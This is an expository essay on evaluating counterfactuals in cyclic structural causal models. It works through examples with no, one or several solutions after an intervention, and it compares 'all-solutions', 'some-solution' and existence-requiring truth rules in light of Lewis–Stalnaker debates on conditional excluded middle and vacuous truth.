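# Evaluating counterfactuals when an intervention leaves no solution or several solutions

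## Structural equations, interventions and why solutions can be missing or multiple

A counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if something were different, for example that a forest would not have burned if an arsonist had stayed at home. One standard way to evaluate such claims uses a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that each describe how one quantity depends on others. Such equations are standard in the social sciences and seem to go back to Sewall Wright's work in the 1920s. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the framework its present form in the 1990s. To learn what would happen if a quantity had a different value, we replace its equation with that value and solve the remaining equations.

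This works when influence runs one way, from causes to effects. It can fail when influence runs in a loop, because the altered equations may then have no solution or several. Such loops are common. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026) gives as examples the interaction of supply, demand and price, gene regulation, and feedback in the climate. When there isn't exactly one solution, solving the equations doesn't determine what would have happened, so someone has to decide which counterfactuals count as true.

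### A model without loops

The forest fire example in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) has three variables, each equal to 0 or 1: L for lightning, ML for the arsonist's lit match, and F for fire. These variables are *endogenous*, meaning the model contains an equation for each. An *exogenous* variable U, whose value is a pair (i, j), represents the factors outside the model that determine whether lightning strikes and whether the arsonist acts. The equations are L = i, ML = j and F = max(L, ML), so either cause is enough for a fire.

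A setting of the exogenous variables is a *context*. In the context (1, 1), lightning strikes and the arsonist drops the match, so L = 1, ML = 1 and F = 1. This assignment is a *solution*, meaning that it gives every variable a value and satisfies every equation.

A *structural equation* is a function that determines the value of one variable from the values of all the others. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) treat each equation as a separate mechanism, which an outside action can change without changing the others. They compare the equals sign to assignment in a programming language, because the values of L (lightning) and ML (match lit) determine F (fire), but setting F does not change L or ML.

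An *intervention* replaces a variable's equation with a constant and leaves all other equations unchanged. Setting ML to 0 is usually written do(ML=0) or ML←0. In the context (1, 1), this intervention gives the equations L = 1, ML = 0 and F = max(L, ML), so F = 1, meaning the lightning would still have burned the forest without the match. Setting both L and ML to 0 gives F = 0. Setting only F to 0, as if someone had soaked the forest in advance, leaves L and ML at 1 because F does not appear in their equations.

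None of this takes any searching. L and ML come first, then F, and each step has one possible result.

### Three loops solved by hand

Suppose two variables, X and Y, each depend on the other, and there are no exogenous variables, so there is only one context to consider.

Suppose first that X = Y and Y = X, with both variables ranging over {0, 1}. Of the four possible assignments, (0, 0) and (1, 1) satisfy both equations and the other two satisfy neither. This loop therefore has two solutions, and the equations don't determine which one holds.

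If we change one equation so that X = Y and Y = 1−X, the loop has no solution. Substituting the second equation into the first gives X = 1−X, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies.

The last loop comes from Joseph Halpern's *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* (2000), which works out the logic of such models. The equations are X = Y and Y = −X, with both variables ranging over {−1, 0, 1}. Substitution gives X = −X, so the only solution is X = 0 and Y = 0. A loop can therefore have exactly one solution, but this depends on the range. If 0 is removed from the range, the same equations over {−1, 1} are the unsolvable loop with different labels.

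The context can affect the number of solutions as much as the range does. Ferradini, Gitton and Vilasini (2025), in *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem*, give a model with one exogenous bit u and the equations X₁ = X₂ and X₂ = X₁ ⊕ u over {0, 1}, where ⊕ is addition modulo 2. If u = 0, the second equation becomes X₂ = X₁, and there are two solutions. If u = 1, it requires X₂ to differ from X₁, and there are none. One therefore has to specify both the context and the intervention when asking how many solutions a looped model has.

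### Recursive, unique-solution and general models

Halpern sorts causal models into three classes, each containing the one before.

| Class | Requirement | A model in this class but not in a narrower one |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive | Some ordering of the variables in which no variable depends on a later one | The forest fire |
| Unique-solution | Exactly one solution in every context under every intervention | X = Y, Y = −X over {−1, 0, 1} |
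| General | None | X = Y, Y = X over {0, 1} |

Every recursive model is a unique-solution model, because one can solve its equations in order, and an intervention only removes dependencies. To check that Halpern's loop is a unique-solution model, one has to solve it under interventions too. The intervention X←x leaves one solution, Y = −x, and Y←y leaves one solution, X = y.

The words "under every intervention" in the middle row ask for a lot. Some of the literature, Ferradini and colleagues included, calls a model uniquely solvable when the equations as they stand have one solution in every context, and a model can pass that test and still fail Halpern's. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, have a neat example with three real-valued variables:

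- x₁ = x₂ + e₁
- x₂ = x₁ + x₃ + e₂
- x₃ = −x₁ + e₃

Here e₁, e₂ and e₃ are exogenous. Substituting the third equation into the second cancels x₁ and leaves x₂ = e₂ + e₃. The other two values follow, so every context has exactly one solution. Under the intervention x₃←1, the first equation gives x₁ − x₂ = e₁ and the second gives x₁ − x₂ = −1 − e₂, so there is no solution unless e₁ + e₂ = −1. The intervention removed the third mechanism, which had been cancelling the feedback between the first two. A further intervention, x₂←1, cuts the remaining loop and restores a single solution, with x₁ = 1 + e₁.

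An intervention on the same model can instead leave infinitely many solutions. When all three exogenous variables are 0, the model's only solution is x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = 0. Intervening to set x₃ to 0, the value it already had, leaves the equations x₁ = x₂ and x₂ = x₁. Any real number can then be the shared value of x₁ and x₂.

Suppose an intervention fixes every endogenous variable except X. The equation for X is a function, and all its inputs now have values, so it returns one value for X. Any model therefore has exactly one solution under such an intervention. An intervention can leave no solution or several solutions only if it leaves two or more variables free and some of those free variables still depend on one another in a loop.

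It follows that in a model with two variables, every intervention on either of them leaves exactly one solution. Even the loop X = Y, Y = 1−X, which has no solution without an intervention, gives Y = 1 under X←0. A model therefore needs at least three variables for an intervention to leave no solution or several. Halpern gives a three-variable example: X = Y ⊕ Z, Y = X ⊕ Z and Z = X ⊕ Y. Setting X to 0 turns the last two equations into Y = Z and Z = Y, the first of the loops above, which has two solutions. If the equation for Z is instead Z = 1 ⊕ X ⊕ Y, the same intervention produces Y = Z and Z = 1 ⊕ Y, which have no solution.

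Bongers and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for a solution to exist. Saha, Rathore and Garain (2025) prove in *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* that a real-valued model has exactly one solution under every intervention if applying its equations together always shrinks the distance between two assignments by at least some fixed proportion.

### What a solution stands for

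Equations in which X and Y depend on each other may seem to have no causal meaning, because if causes come before their effects, X and Y cannot each cause the other. Wold and Strotz (1960), in *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems*, answered this worry for the systems of simultaneous linear equations that economists use. They proposed that an interdependent system either approximates an underlying causal chain without loops or describes that chain's equilibrium, and that its parameters get their causal meaning from the chain.

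Halpern considers the equilibrium reading for equations in general. On this reading, a change in any variable may change the others, and a solution is an equilibrium, a state in which everything balances. Equations with several solutions therefore have several equilibria, and equations with no solution have none.

Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, consider a row of weights joined by springs between two walls, with friction. With two weights, three equal springs and walls 3 metres apart, each weight comes to rest midway between its neighbours, so the resting positions satisfy Q₁ = Q₂/2 and Q₂ = (Q₁ + 3)/2. These equations form a loop, and their only solution puts the weights at 1 and 2 metres. If the first weight is clamped at 2 metres, the second settles at 2.5. The intervention holds the first weight in place permanently,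 and the solution describes where the rest of the system ends up. Mooij and colleagues build structural equations only for systems that settle into a single equilibrium under each intervention considered, which rules out missing and multiple solutions by assumption.

Models of real systems can have several solutions. In *Synchrony in a Boolean network model of the L-arabinose operon*, Jenkins and Macauley (2016) use nine on/off variables to model the genes with which the bacterium *E. coli* digests the sugar arabinose. Four parameters serve as the context and describe background conditions such as the sugars around the cell. In eleven of the twelve possible conditions, the model has one solution, or fixed point (an assignment that the equations map to itself), and it matches the biology. In the twelfth, with a medium level of arabinose and no glucose, the model is bistable, and so are the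 real genes. I think this is the best reason to take models with several solutions seriously, because the second solution corresponds to something a cell can do.

Halpern's example of rabbit and wolf populations works less well, at least in its textbook form. In the Lotka–Volterra model, which Mooij and colleagues analyse, the rabbit population holds steady if there are no rabbits or if the number of wolves has one particular value, say ten. If the number of wolves is fixed at ten, any number of rabbits is an equilibrium, whereas a structural equation for rabbits would have to give a single value. An equilibrium condition can therefore serve as a structural equation only if it determines its variable, which has to be checked.

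The other reading puts time back in. Replace X by a series X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on, one variable for each moment, and let every equation compute a value from earlier values only. The result is a recursive model, with one history for each starting point. If the values settle down, Halpern expects them to settle at a solution of the original equations. He seems to hold the converse as well, that if they never settle, there is no solution. (The printed sentence says "stabilizes", but the argument needs "does not stabilize".)

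The converse is false. For example, if the loop X = Y, Y = X starts at (0, 1) and both variables update simultaneously, it alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) forever, although (0, 0) and (1, 1) are both solutions. Jenkins and Macauley discuss a two-variable network with the same behaviour and regard the alternation as an artefact of simultaneous updating. If the variables update one at a time in random order, the system reaches a fixed point with probability 1. The order of updating doesn't change the fixed points, but it can change which one the system reaches. In the loop above, starting from (0, 1), updating X first leads to (1, 1) and updating Y first leads to (0, 0).

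A solution is a state in which the system could rest, but the system may never reach it, even if the solution is unique. Halpern's loop X = Y, Y = −X has (0, 0) as its only solution, but if it starts from (1, 1) and both variables are updated simultaneously, it passes through (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) before returning to (1, 1). *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) gives the general rule for a linear loop in which X depends on Y with coefficient a and Y on X with coefficient b. The loop has a unique solution whenever ab ≠ 1, but simultaneous updating converges only when ab lies strictly between −1 and 1. Halpern's loop has ab = −1, just outside that range.

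The time-indexed version can avoid the problem when the timing is known. Halpern and Pearl say that restricting attention to recursive models loses little generality, because one can always attach times to events and so put the variables in order. But the time-indexed model needs a starting state and an order of updating, which the looped equations don't contain, and Mooij and colleagues point out that different dynamics can lead to identical structural equations. Someone who knows only how the equilibria respond to interventions therefore has only the looped model to work with.

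### The steps of an evaluation

For a recursive model, evaluating a counterfactual means intervening, solving and reading off the answer. A general model needs more steps:

1. **Intervene.** Replace the equations of the variables in the "if" clause by constants. Keep the context and all other equations.
2. **List the solutions** of the altered equations in that context.
3. **Apply a truth rule**, such as requiring the "then" clause to hold in every solution, or in at least one.
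4. **Treat the empty case.** If the list is empty, a claim about every solution is true for want of a counterexample, and one has to decide whether to accept it.
5. **Check the inferences** drawn from the answer, since some that are safe in unique-solution models fail in general ones.
6. **Narrow the set of solutions** if something beyond the equations justifies it, such as knowledge of where the system started.
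7. **Act**, if the point of the question was to choose between options, by comparing the solutions that each option leaves.

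## Listing the solutions and choosing between "in all" and "in some"

### A model with one solution, two or none

A model with three variables is enough to show where these steps become difficult. W, Y and Z each equal 0 or 1, and there are no exogenous variables. The equations are:

- W = Y AND Z, which is 1 if Y and Z are both 1, and 0 otherwise
- Y = Z
- Z = Y if W = 1, and Z = 1−Y if W = 0

W could be a lamp that lights when two switches, Y and Z, are both up. A rod keeps Y in the same position as Z. A motor moves Z to match Y while the lamp is lit, and to the opposite position while the lamp is dark.

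There are eight possible assignments, written here in the order (W, Y, Z). The equation Y = Z rules out the four in which Y and Z differ. Of the other four, (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0) violate W = Y AND Z. In (0, 0, 0) the lamp is dark, so Z should be the opposite of Y, but the two are equal. The only solution is therefore (1, 1, 1), with both switches up and the lamp lit.

Now suppose someone rewires the lamp so that it is always lit. Under this intervention, W←1, the equation for Z becomes Z = Y. Together with Y = Z, this leaves two solutions, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The intervention adds a solution even though W was already 1. Only the original equation for W excluded (1, 0, 0), because the lamp could not be lit with the switches down, and the intervention removed that equation.

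If someone unplugs the lamp instead, the intervention W←0 turns the equation for Z into Z = 1−Y, which contradicts Y = Z. The rod and the motor work against each other, and there is no solution. The next section discusses how to evaluate counterfactuals that begin "if W were 0".

The same method gives the solutions for every intervention on a single variable:

| Intervention | Solutions (W, Y, Z) |
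|---|---|
| None | (1, 1, 1) |
| W←1 | (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) |
| W←0 | None |
| Y←1 | (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) |
| Y←0 | (0, 0, 1) |
| Z←1 | (1, 1, 1) |
| Z←0 | (0, 0, 0) |

The table omits interventions on two variables, which always leave exactly one solution.

### Two truth rules

Once we have listed the solutions, we need a rule for deciding whether a counterfactual is true. Halpern uses two rules, written in notation he adapts from dynamic logic, which is used to reason about what holds after a program runs. In both, φ stands for any claim built from statements such as Y = 0 with "and", "or" and "not".

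The *all-solutions counterfactual* [X←x]φ is true in a context if φ holds in every solution after the intervention. The *some-solution counterfactual* ⟨X←x⟩φ is true if φ holds in at least one.

Each rule can be defined from the other. A claim holds in at least one solution exactly when its negation does not hold in all of them, so

⟨X←x⟩φ = not [X←x] not-φ.

Logicians call this relation *duality*. For example, after W←1, Y = 1 does not hold in every solution, so Y = 0 holds in at least one. The special case ⟨X←x⟩true holds exactly when the intervention leaves at least one solution, because "true" stands for a claim that cannot fail, such as "Y = 0 or Y ≠ 0".

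If there is exactly one solution s, the two rules agree on every claim, because "φ holds in every solution" and "φ holds in at least one solution" both mean that φ holds in s.

Conversely, the two rules agree on every claim only if there is exactly one solution. If there are two different solutions, some variable has different values in them. The claim that this variable has its value from the first solution is then true in some solution but not in all. If there are no solutions, every counterfactual is true under the all-solutions rule and false under the some-solution rule.

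Recursive models don't require a choice between "in all" and "in some", because an intervention on a recursive model always leaves exactly one solution. Halpern and Pearl can therefore read [X←x]φ as a claim about "the counterfactual world that would arise".

When the intervention leaves a single solution s, we can also apply "not" and "or" either before or after [X←x] with the same result. Exactly one of φ and not-φ holds in s, so [X←x]not-φ is equivalent to not-[X←x]φ. Similarly, "φ or ψ" holds in s exactly when φ holds in s or ψ does, so [X←x](φ or ψ) is equivalent to [X←x]φ or [X←x]ψ.

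### What a second solution changes

Both equivalences fail after W←1, where the solutions are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1):

| Claim | Holds in all solutions | Holds in some solution |
|---|---|---|
| Y = Z | Yes | Yes |
| Y = 0 or Y = 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Y = 0 | No | Yes |
| Y = 1 | No | Yes |
| Y = 0 and Z = 1 | No | No |

The claim "Y = 0 or Y = 1" holds in all solutions, but neither "Y = 0" nor "Y = 1" does. The position of "not" now matters too. The formula not-[W←1](Y = 0) is true because it means only that Y = 0 fails in at least one solution. The formula [W←1]not-(Y = 0) is false because it requires Y to differ from 0 in every solution, and Y is 0 in (1, 0, 0).

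Under the all-solutions rule, if two claims are each true, so is their conjunction, because both hold in every solution. But "A or B" can be true when neither A nor B is. Under the some-solution rule, "A or B" is true only if at least one of them is, but two true claims can have a false conjunction. Here, Y = 0 and Z = 1 are each true under that rule because each holds in one of the two solutions, but their conjunction is false because no solution has both.

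Halpern illustrates these failures with the loop X = Y, Y = X over {0, 1}, the same loop that W←1 leaves between Y and Z. His loop has two solutions without any intervention, (0, 0) and (1, 1), so "X = 0 or X = 1" holds in all solutions while neither X = 0 nor X = 1 does. The failures therefore come from having two solutions, whether or not an intervention produced them.

Halpern's original definition, however, mishandled "or" when there are several solutions, as he points out in a footnote to *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2018). The 2000 paper defined truth for formulas of the form [X←x](Y = y) and extended it to "or" in what he called the obvious way, so that a disjunction is true if one of its halves is. Under that definition, [W←1](Y = 0 or Y = 1) is true only if Y is 0 in every solution or 1 in every solution, so it is false when Y is 0 in one solution and 1 in another.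 The corrected definition checks the whole disjunction in each solution, which makes the formula true.

Halpern says that the axioms in the 2000 paper need this correction to be sound for general models. Under one axiom, a variable takes one of the values in its range in every solution, and W←1 would be a counterexample under the uncorrected definition. The 2000 paper's loop example also needs the corrected reading, so the mistake was in the definition, not in how Halpern used it. The original notation could join claims about different contexts inside one pair of brackets, but it isn't clear how to check such a disjunction solution by solution. Halpern therefore moved the context out of the formula, so a formula can no longer join claims about different contexts.

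Under the all-solutions rule, a statement can also be true while the corresponding counterfactual with an empty intervention is false. Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, writes the standard definition with the actual state explicit and notes that the truth of a counterfactual doesn't depend on that state. If the loop X = Y, Y = X is actually in the state (0, 0), the statement "X = 0" is true, but the all-solutions formula for X = 0 with an empty intervention is false because (1, 1) is also a solution.

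### Reading "would" and "might"

Suppose "would" followed the some-solution rule. Then it would be true that if the lamp were wired to stay lit, switch Y would be down, and also true that switch Y would be up. But people normally combine "would" claims. For example, if Ann would come to the party and Ben would come, then both would come. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* calls this principle *agglomeration* and treats it as common ground between the main theories. Here it would imply that the switch would be both up and down, which is true in no solution. The all-solutions rule avoids this problem because two claims that each hold in every solution also hold together in every solution.

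Two true "might" claims, by contrast, can't always be combined. The switch might be up and it might be down, but it doesn't follow that it might be both. The some-solution rule gives this result, and *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (Barbero, 2026) calls ⟨X←x⟩φ the "might-counterfactual". By duality, "Y would be 1" and "Y might not be 1" contradict each other, as they do in ordinary speech.

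Beckers also gives a reason to use these rules in models without loops. Consider a patient who received no treatment and did not recover. An ordinary causal model without loops must contain an exogenous variable whose actual value determines whether she would have recovered with treatment. Beckers considers this unrealistic and instead allows an equation to return several possible values. Both outcomes of treatment are then possible, so it is true that she might have recovered and that she might not have, but false that she would have. Beckers quotes the statisticians Dawid and Senn, who object that unique counterfactual outcomes make sense only if the present state of the universe and the laws of physics determine the universe's whole future.

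The two outcomes in Beckers's example come from an equation that allows both, whereas in a looped model each equation returns a single value and the loop produces the two outcomes. The truth rules apply the same way in both cases because they depend only on the list of outcomes.

The all-solutions rule makes "would" very demanding, since a single contrary solution makes a claim false. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues on similar grounds that most ordinary counterfactuals are false, as described in the main Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on counterfactuals. Quantum mechanics allows a minute chance that all the air in an office would tunnel outside. So if you were in your office, the air might not be there, and it seems false that you would breathe normally. One reply, from Karen Lewis, is that the context of a conversation usually excludes such remote possibilities.

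This worry is less serious for a causal model, because the modeler has already decided which possibilities to include. The air in the office can tunnel away only if the variables and equations allow it. But the all-solutions rule gives equal weight to every outcome that is a solution.

Lassiter, in *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals*, argues that giving the alternatives equal weight is sometimes a mistake. A beagle owner might sensibly say, "If I had a different kind of dog, I'd probably have a schnauzer, though I might have a pug." But this would be false if "probably a schnauzer, possibly a pug" had to hold for each alternative breed separately. Lassiter proposes weighting the alternatives by their probability. His examples have an "if" clause that many different interventions could satisfy, whereas W←1 is one intervention with two solutions. Applying his idea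 here would require probabilities for the two solutions, which the equations don't supply.

### When two possibilities tie

Philosophers were debating this choice before Pearl developed his framework. Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) proposed that "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true if, among the possible worlds where A is true, C holds in those most similar to the actual world. Lewis allowed several worlds to tie for most similar and required C to hold in all of them, while Stalnaker required that there be only one most similar world.

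The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes the disagreement using a *selection function*, which takes a world and an "if" clause and returns the closest worlds where the clause is true. Stalnaker also requires the function to return at most one world.

The standard test case, which Lewis took from Quine, concerns the composers Georges Bizet, who was French, and Giuseppe Verdi, who was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian, or would Verdi have been French? Neither answer seems more true than the other.

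Halpern's three-variable model from the previous section, X = Y ⊕ Z, Y = X ⊕ Z and Z = X ⊕ Y, has the same structure. Let Y be Bizet's nationality and Z Verdi's, with 0 for French and 1 for Italian, and let X be 1 if they differ. The actual state (X, Y, Z) is (1, 0, 1), which satisfies all three equations. Making the composers compatriots is the intervention X←0, which leaves two solutions: (0, 0, 0), where both are French, and (0, 1, 1), where both are Italian. Each differs from the actual state in exactly two variables, so counting differences doesn't decide between them. The model is absurd as an account of what causes nationality, but its solutions match the possible combinations of nationalities.

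The lamp would be a worse illustration because W is already 1 before the intervention W←1. Lewis and Stalnaker both hold that the actual world is closer to itself than any other world is, so they would find no tie there. This is one reason to ask later whether a model's solutions can represent closest worlds at all.

Lewis's verdict on the composers matches the all-solutions rule. As *Defending Conditional Excluded Middle* reports, he held that "if they were compatriots, they would be Italian" and "if they were compatriots, they would be non-Italian" are both false. Stalnaker replied that both are indeterminate but their disjunction is true.

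To make sense of that reply, Stalnaker used a method from Bas van Fraassen called *supervaluation*. It treats "most similar" as a vague phrase that we can make precise in several ways, each of which selects a single closest world. A sentence is true if it is true on every way of making the phrase precise, false if it is false on every way, and indeterminate otherwise.

In the composers example, each way of making similarity precise selects one of the two solutions. "Bizet would be Italian" is true if we select (0, 1, 1) and false if we select (0, 0, 0), so it is indeterminate. "Either Bizet would be Italian or Bizet would not be Italian" is true with either selection, so it is true overall.

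| Claim about what would hold if they were compatriots | All-solutions rule | Some-solution rule | Supervaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bizet and Verdi would share a nationality | True | True | True |
| Bizet would be Italian | False | True | Indeterminate |
| It is not the case that Bizet would be Italian | True | False | Indeterminate |
| Either Bizet would be Italian, or Bizet would not be Italian | False | True | True |

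Supervaluation and the all-solutions rule count the same simple "would" claims as true. Under supervaluation, such a claim is true if its consequent (the "then" clause) holds whichever solution we select, which means that it holds in all of them. The two approaches disagree about whether simple claims that are not true are false or indeterminate, and about sentences that combine several "would" claims.

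### Conditional excluded middle

The last row of the table is an instance of *conditional excluded middle*, the principle that for any A and C, either C would be true if A were true, or not-C would be true if A were true. The all-solutions rule violates this principle whenever C holds in one solution and fails in another. As *Credences for strict conditionals* notes, any theory that requires C to hold in every relevant world also violates it, unless the theory changes classical logic somewhere.

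The some-solution rule satisfies the principle whenever there is a solution, because any solution makes either C or not-C true, so at least one of the two claims holds. But this is a poor reason, because when two solutions disagree about C, both claims hold, and a "would" claim no longer rules out its opposite.

In Lewis and Stalnaker's framework, conditional excluded middle is equivalent to two other principles, given that there is always at least one closest world when A is possible. One lets "not" move in and out of a "would" claim, and the other does the same for "or". These are the two equivalences that failed after W←1. Anyone who accepts one of the three principles therefore has to accept the other two, and also that there is only one closest world.

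Ordinary speech gives some support to the principle. If someone tells you that it's not the case that you would live if you ate a certain mushroom, you conclude that you would die. That doesn't follow under the all-solutions rule, because the denial is true if you die in even one solution. James Higginbotham noticed a similar pattern with groups. "No one would decline if they were invited" seems to mean the same as "everyone would not decline if they were invited". Under the all-solutions rule, the first could be true even if everyone might decline, as long as no one was certain to.

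Another argument comes from probability judgements, which the philosopher Mandelkern argues support conditional excluded middle and count against duality. Suppose that nobody ever flips a certain fair coin. Most people think it is 50% likely that the coin would have landed heads if someone had flipped it, and 50% likely that it would have landed tails. The two claims cannot both be true, so their probabilities add up to a 100% chance that one of them is true, as conditional excluded middle implies. If both outcomes were open, the all-solutions rule would make both claims false, so each should have probability 0.

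The coin argument doesn't carry over easily to a loop. Halpern and Pearl get probabilities for counterfactuals by assigning probabilities to contexts. If half the probability goes to contexts in which the coin would land heads, the counterfactual has probability 50%, and conditional excluded middle holds in each context because each has one solution. The lamp model has only one context, and after W←1 that context has two solutions. Assigning probabilities to contexts can't divide probability between them, so the 50% would have to come from somewhere else.

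Lewis's main argument against conditional excluded middle is that it conflicts with duality. After W←1, it seems right that Y might be 0 and that it might be 1. If Y might be 0, then by duality it's false that Y would be something other than 0. By conditional excluded middle, it follows that Y would be 0. The same reasoning shows that Y would be 1. So if we keep both principles, "might" means the same as "would" whenever a solution exists, and a model with two solutions leads to a contradiction.

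Stalnaker gives up duality. He takes "if John had been invited, he might have come" to mean "it might be that if John had been invited, he would have come", where "might" usually expresses what is possible given what someone knows. As Hannikainen notes, whether such a claim is true then depends on the speaker. *Defending Conditional Excluded Middle* likewise argues that duality is the weak point in Lewis's argument. Santorio, in *Conditional Excluded Middle in Informational Semantics*, tries to keep conditional excluded middle and the clash between "would not" and "might". He shows that this requires a non-standard account of when one sentence follows from another. He develops such an account for ordinary "if" sentences, such as "if it rains, the match is off", and thinks it could be extended to counterfactuals.

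Conditional excluded middle also has drawbacks outside the study of language. *Consequences of conditional excluded middle* argues that the principle implies that physicalism is false and that no two things can share all their qualities, and accepts both conclusions. Supervaluation has a different drawback, since it makes "Bizet would be Italian" neither true nor false. Williamson (1988), in *Bivalence and subjunctive conditionals*, sides with Lewis partly to avoid this. If we distinguish denying a conditional from denying its consequent, we can say that the conditional is false, and every counterfactual is then either true or false.

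For a causal model, the choice depends on whether the equations and the context are meant to be a complete description. If they are, the all-solutions rule is the better reading of "would". After W←1, no further fact could make it true that Y would be 0 or that Y would be 1, so Stalnaker's reading of "might" as expressing ignorance does not apply. The remaining equations, Y = Z and Z = Y, are unchanged when 0 and 1 are swapped, so they give no reason to prefer either solution.

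If the equations leave something out, Stalnaker's view becomes more attractive. Suppose switch Y is down and switch Z is up when someone wires the lamp to stay lit. If the rod acts first, both switches end up in the up position, and if the motor acts first, both end up down. Then there is a fact about what would happen, and a person who doesn't know which part acts first can say that Y might be 0 in the sense Stalnaker intended.

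## Deciding what to say when there is no solution

The intervention W←0, which unplugs the lamp, leaves no solution. Under the all-solutions rule, "switch Y would be down" is true unless some solution has Y = 1, so here it is true. For the same reason, "switch Y would be up" and "the lamp would be lit" are also true, even though the intervention turns the lamp off.

Logicians call this *vacuous truth*. A claim about every member of a group is true if the group is empty, because no member makes it false. In Kocurek's example from *Counterpossibles*, an office has no zebras in it, so it is true that all the zebras in the office are wearing pants.

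### Three rules and an empty list

The some-solution rule gives the opposite result. After W←0, there is no solution to make a claim true, so every claim is false, including "the lamp would be dark".

Under a third rule, a counterfactual is true if at least one solution exists and φ holds in all of them. This *existence-requiring counterfactual* combines the all-solutions rule, [X←x]φ, with the condition ⟨X←x⟩true. Halpern mentions this combination in a footnote as a way to state that an intervention gives some variable a single definite value.

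| Rule | No solution | One solution | Several solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-solutions | True for every φ | True if φ holds in it | True if φ holds in all of them |
| Some-solution | False for every φ | True if φ holds in it | True if φ holds in at least one |
| Existence-requiring | False for every φ | True if φ holds in it | True if φ holds in all of them |

The existence-requiring counterfactual is true exactly when the other two are both true.

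When there is no solution, every claim has the same truth value under a given rule, even if the claim is unrelated to the conflict. Suppose we add two variables, A and B, to the forest fire model, with the equations A = B and B = 1−A, and don't connect them to the other variables. A solution has to satisfy every equation, so the enlarged model has none unless an intervention sets A or B. Under the all-solutions rule, it is then true both that the forest would have burned if the arsonist had stayed at home and that it would not have. Under the existence-requiring rule, both claims are false. A modeller can avoid this by solving only the equations that the fire depends on, but none of the three rules includes this step.

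### Stating that a solution exists

Someone who uses the all-solutions rule needs to tell vacuous truths from ordinary ones, and can do so by checking the formula ⟨X←x⟩true, which holds exactly when a solution exists. In the lamp model, ⟨W←0⟩true is false, so the "would" claims about W←0 are only vacuously true.

Simple counterfactuals can also express that a solution exists, if the language includes negation. The formulas [W←0](Y = 0) and [W←0](Y = 1) are both true only if there is no solution, because Y cannot have two values in one solution. Denying that both are true therefore amounts to saying that a solution exists.

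David Galles and Judea Pearl, who proposed the first axioms for these counterfactuals in the late 1990s, used a language that has no "not" or "or", only conjunctions of simple counterfactuals, such as "[X←x](Y = y) and [X←x](Z = z)". It can express that W←0 has no solution, through a conjunction of two conflicting results, but it can't express that W←0 has a solution, because that would require a denial.

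Halpern warns that this makes the language nearly useless for general models. If there are infinitely many variables, every formula in the language is trivially satisfiable, meaning that some model makes it true. One such model consists of infinitely many separate copies of the loop X = Y, Y = 1−X. A formula is finite, so each intervention in it leaves some copies untouched, and those copies have no solution. Every simple counterfactual in the formula is therefore vacuously true, and so is any conjunction of them, even one in which the same intervention would make Y both 0 and 1.

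Every list of causal claims in this language is consistent when we allow general models, so there is nothing to check. For unique-solution models, checking consistency is NP-hard, which means that it is at least as difficult as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. The difficulty disappears for general models only because models with no solutions satisfy every claim.

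With finitely many variables, no model satisfies every such formula. An intervention that fixes all variables but one always leaves exactly one solution, so in a model whose only variables are W, Y and Z, [Y←0, Z←0](W = 0) and [Y←0, Z←0](W = 1) cannot both be true. Halpern suspects that nearly trivial models may still satisfy formulas too easily, and concludes that the language is "simply too weak". His own language allows "not" and "or", so we can add ⟨X←x⟩true to the list of claims for each intervention we care about, which rules out models in which any of these interventions has no solution.

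### Accepting vacuous truth or requiring a solution

Halpern counts every "would" counterfactual as vacuously true when the intervention leaves no solution. One definition then covers every case, the duality between "would" and "might" holds without exceptions, and "if the lamp were dark, it would be dark" is true whether or not a solution exists.

The drawback is that "would" no longer implies "might". After W←0, it's true that switch Y would be down and false that it might be. Kocurek notes that many philosophers find this implausible for counterfactuals in general, and that some of them give up duality to avoid it. It can also mislead anyone who treats "Y would be 0" as information about Y, such as an agent predicting the results of its own actions.

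The existence-requiring rule avoids both problems, because it counts neither "Y would be 0" nor "Y would be 1" as true. But it also makes "if the lamp were dark, it would be dark" false, along with "switch Y would be either up or down". These sound like claims that no fact about lamps could refute. *Absurdism* is Kocurek's name for the view that all or most counterfactuals with impossible "if" clauses are false. Kocurek says "most" because an absurdist may want to exempt "if A were the case, A would be the case". That exemption would be awkward here, because if we accept that the lamp would be dark, it's hard to see why we should reject "the lamp would be dark or Y would be 0", which follows from it.

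The rule also needs a matching reading of "might". If we keep the some-solution rule for "might", then after W←0 both "Y might be 0" and "Y would be something other than 0" are false, so duality fails. If we keep duality, every "might" claim is true when there is no solution. The second option has some appeal, since people do say that if the impossible had happened, anything could have happened.

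Choosing between the two rules means deciding which formula should translate the English word "would". The choice doesn't affect what we can express. We get the existence-requiring counterfactual by adding ⟨X←x⟩true to the all-solutions one, and we can recover the all-solutions counterfactual as "if a solution exists, then the existence-requiring counterfactual is true". David Lewis pointed out in 1973 that the corresponding conditionals in his theory can be defined from each other in this way.

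### Leaving the claim undefined

A third truth value, "undefined", would cover counterfactuals whose intervention leaves no solution, so "Y would be 0" and "Y would be 1" would be neither true nor false. The linguist Kai von Fintel made a similar proposal for ordinary language in 1998. He suggested that a speaker who uses a counterfactual takes for granted that its "if" clause is possible, and that an impossible "if" clause causes a kind of presupposition failure.

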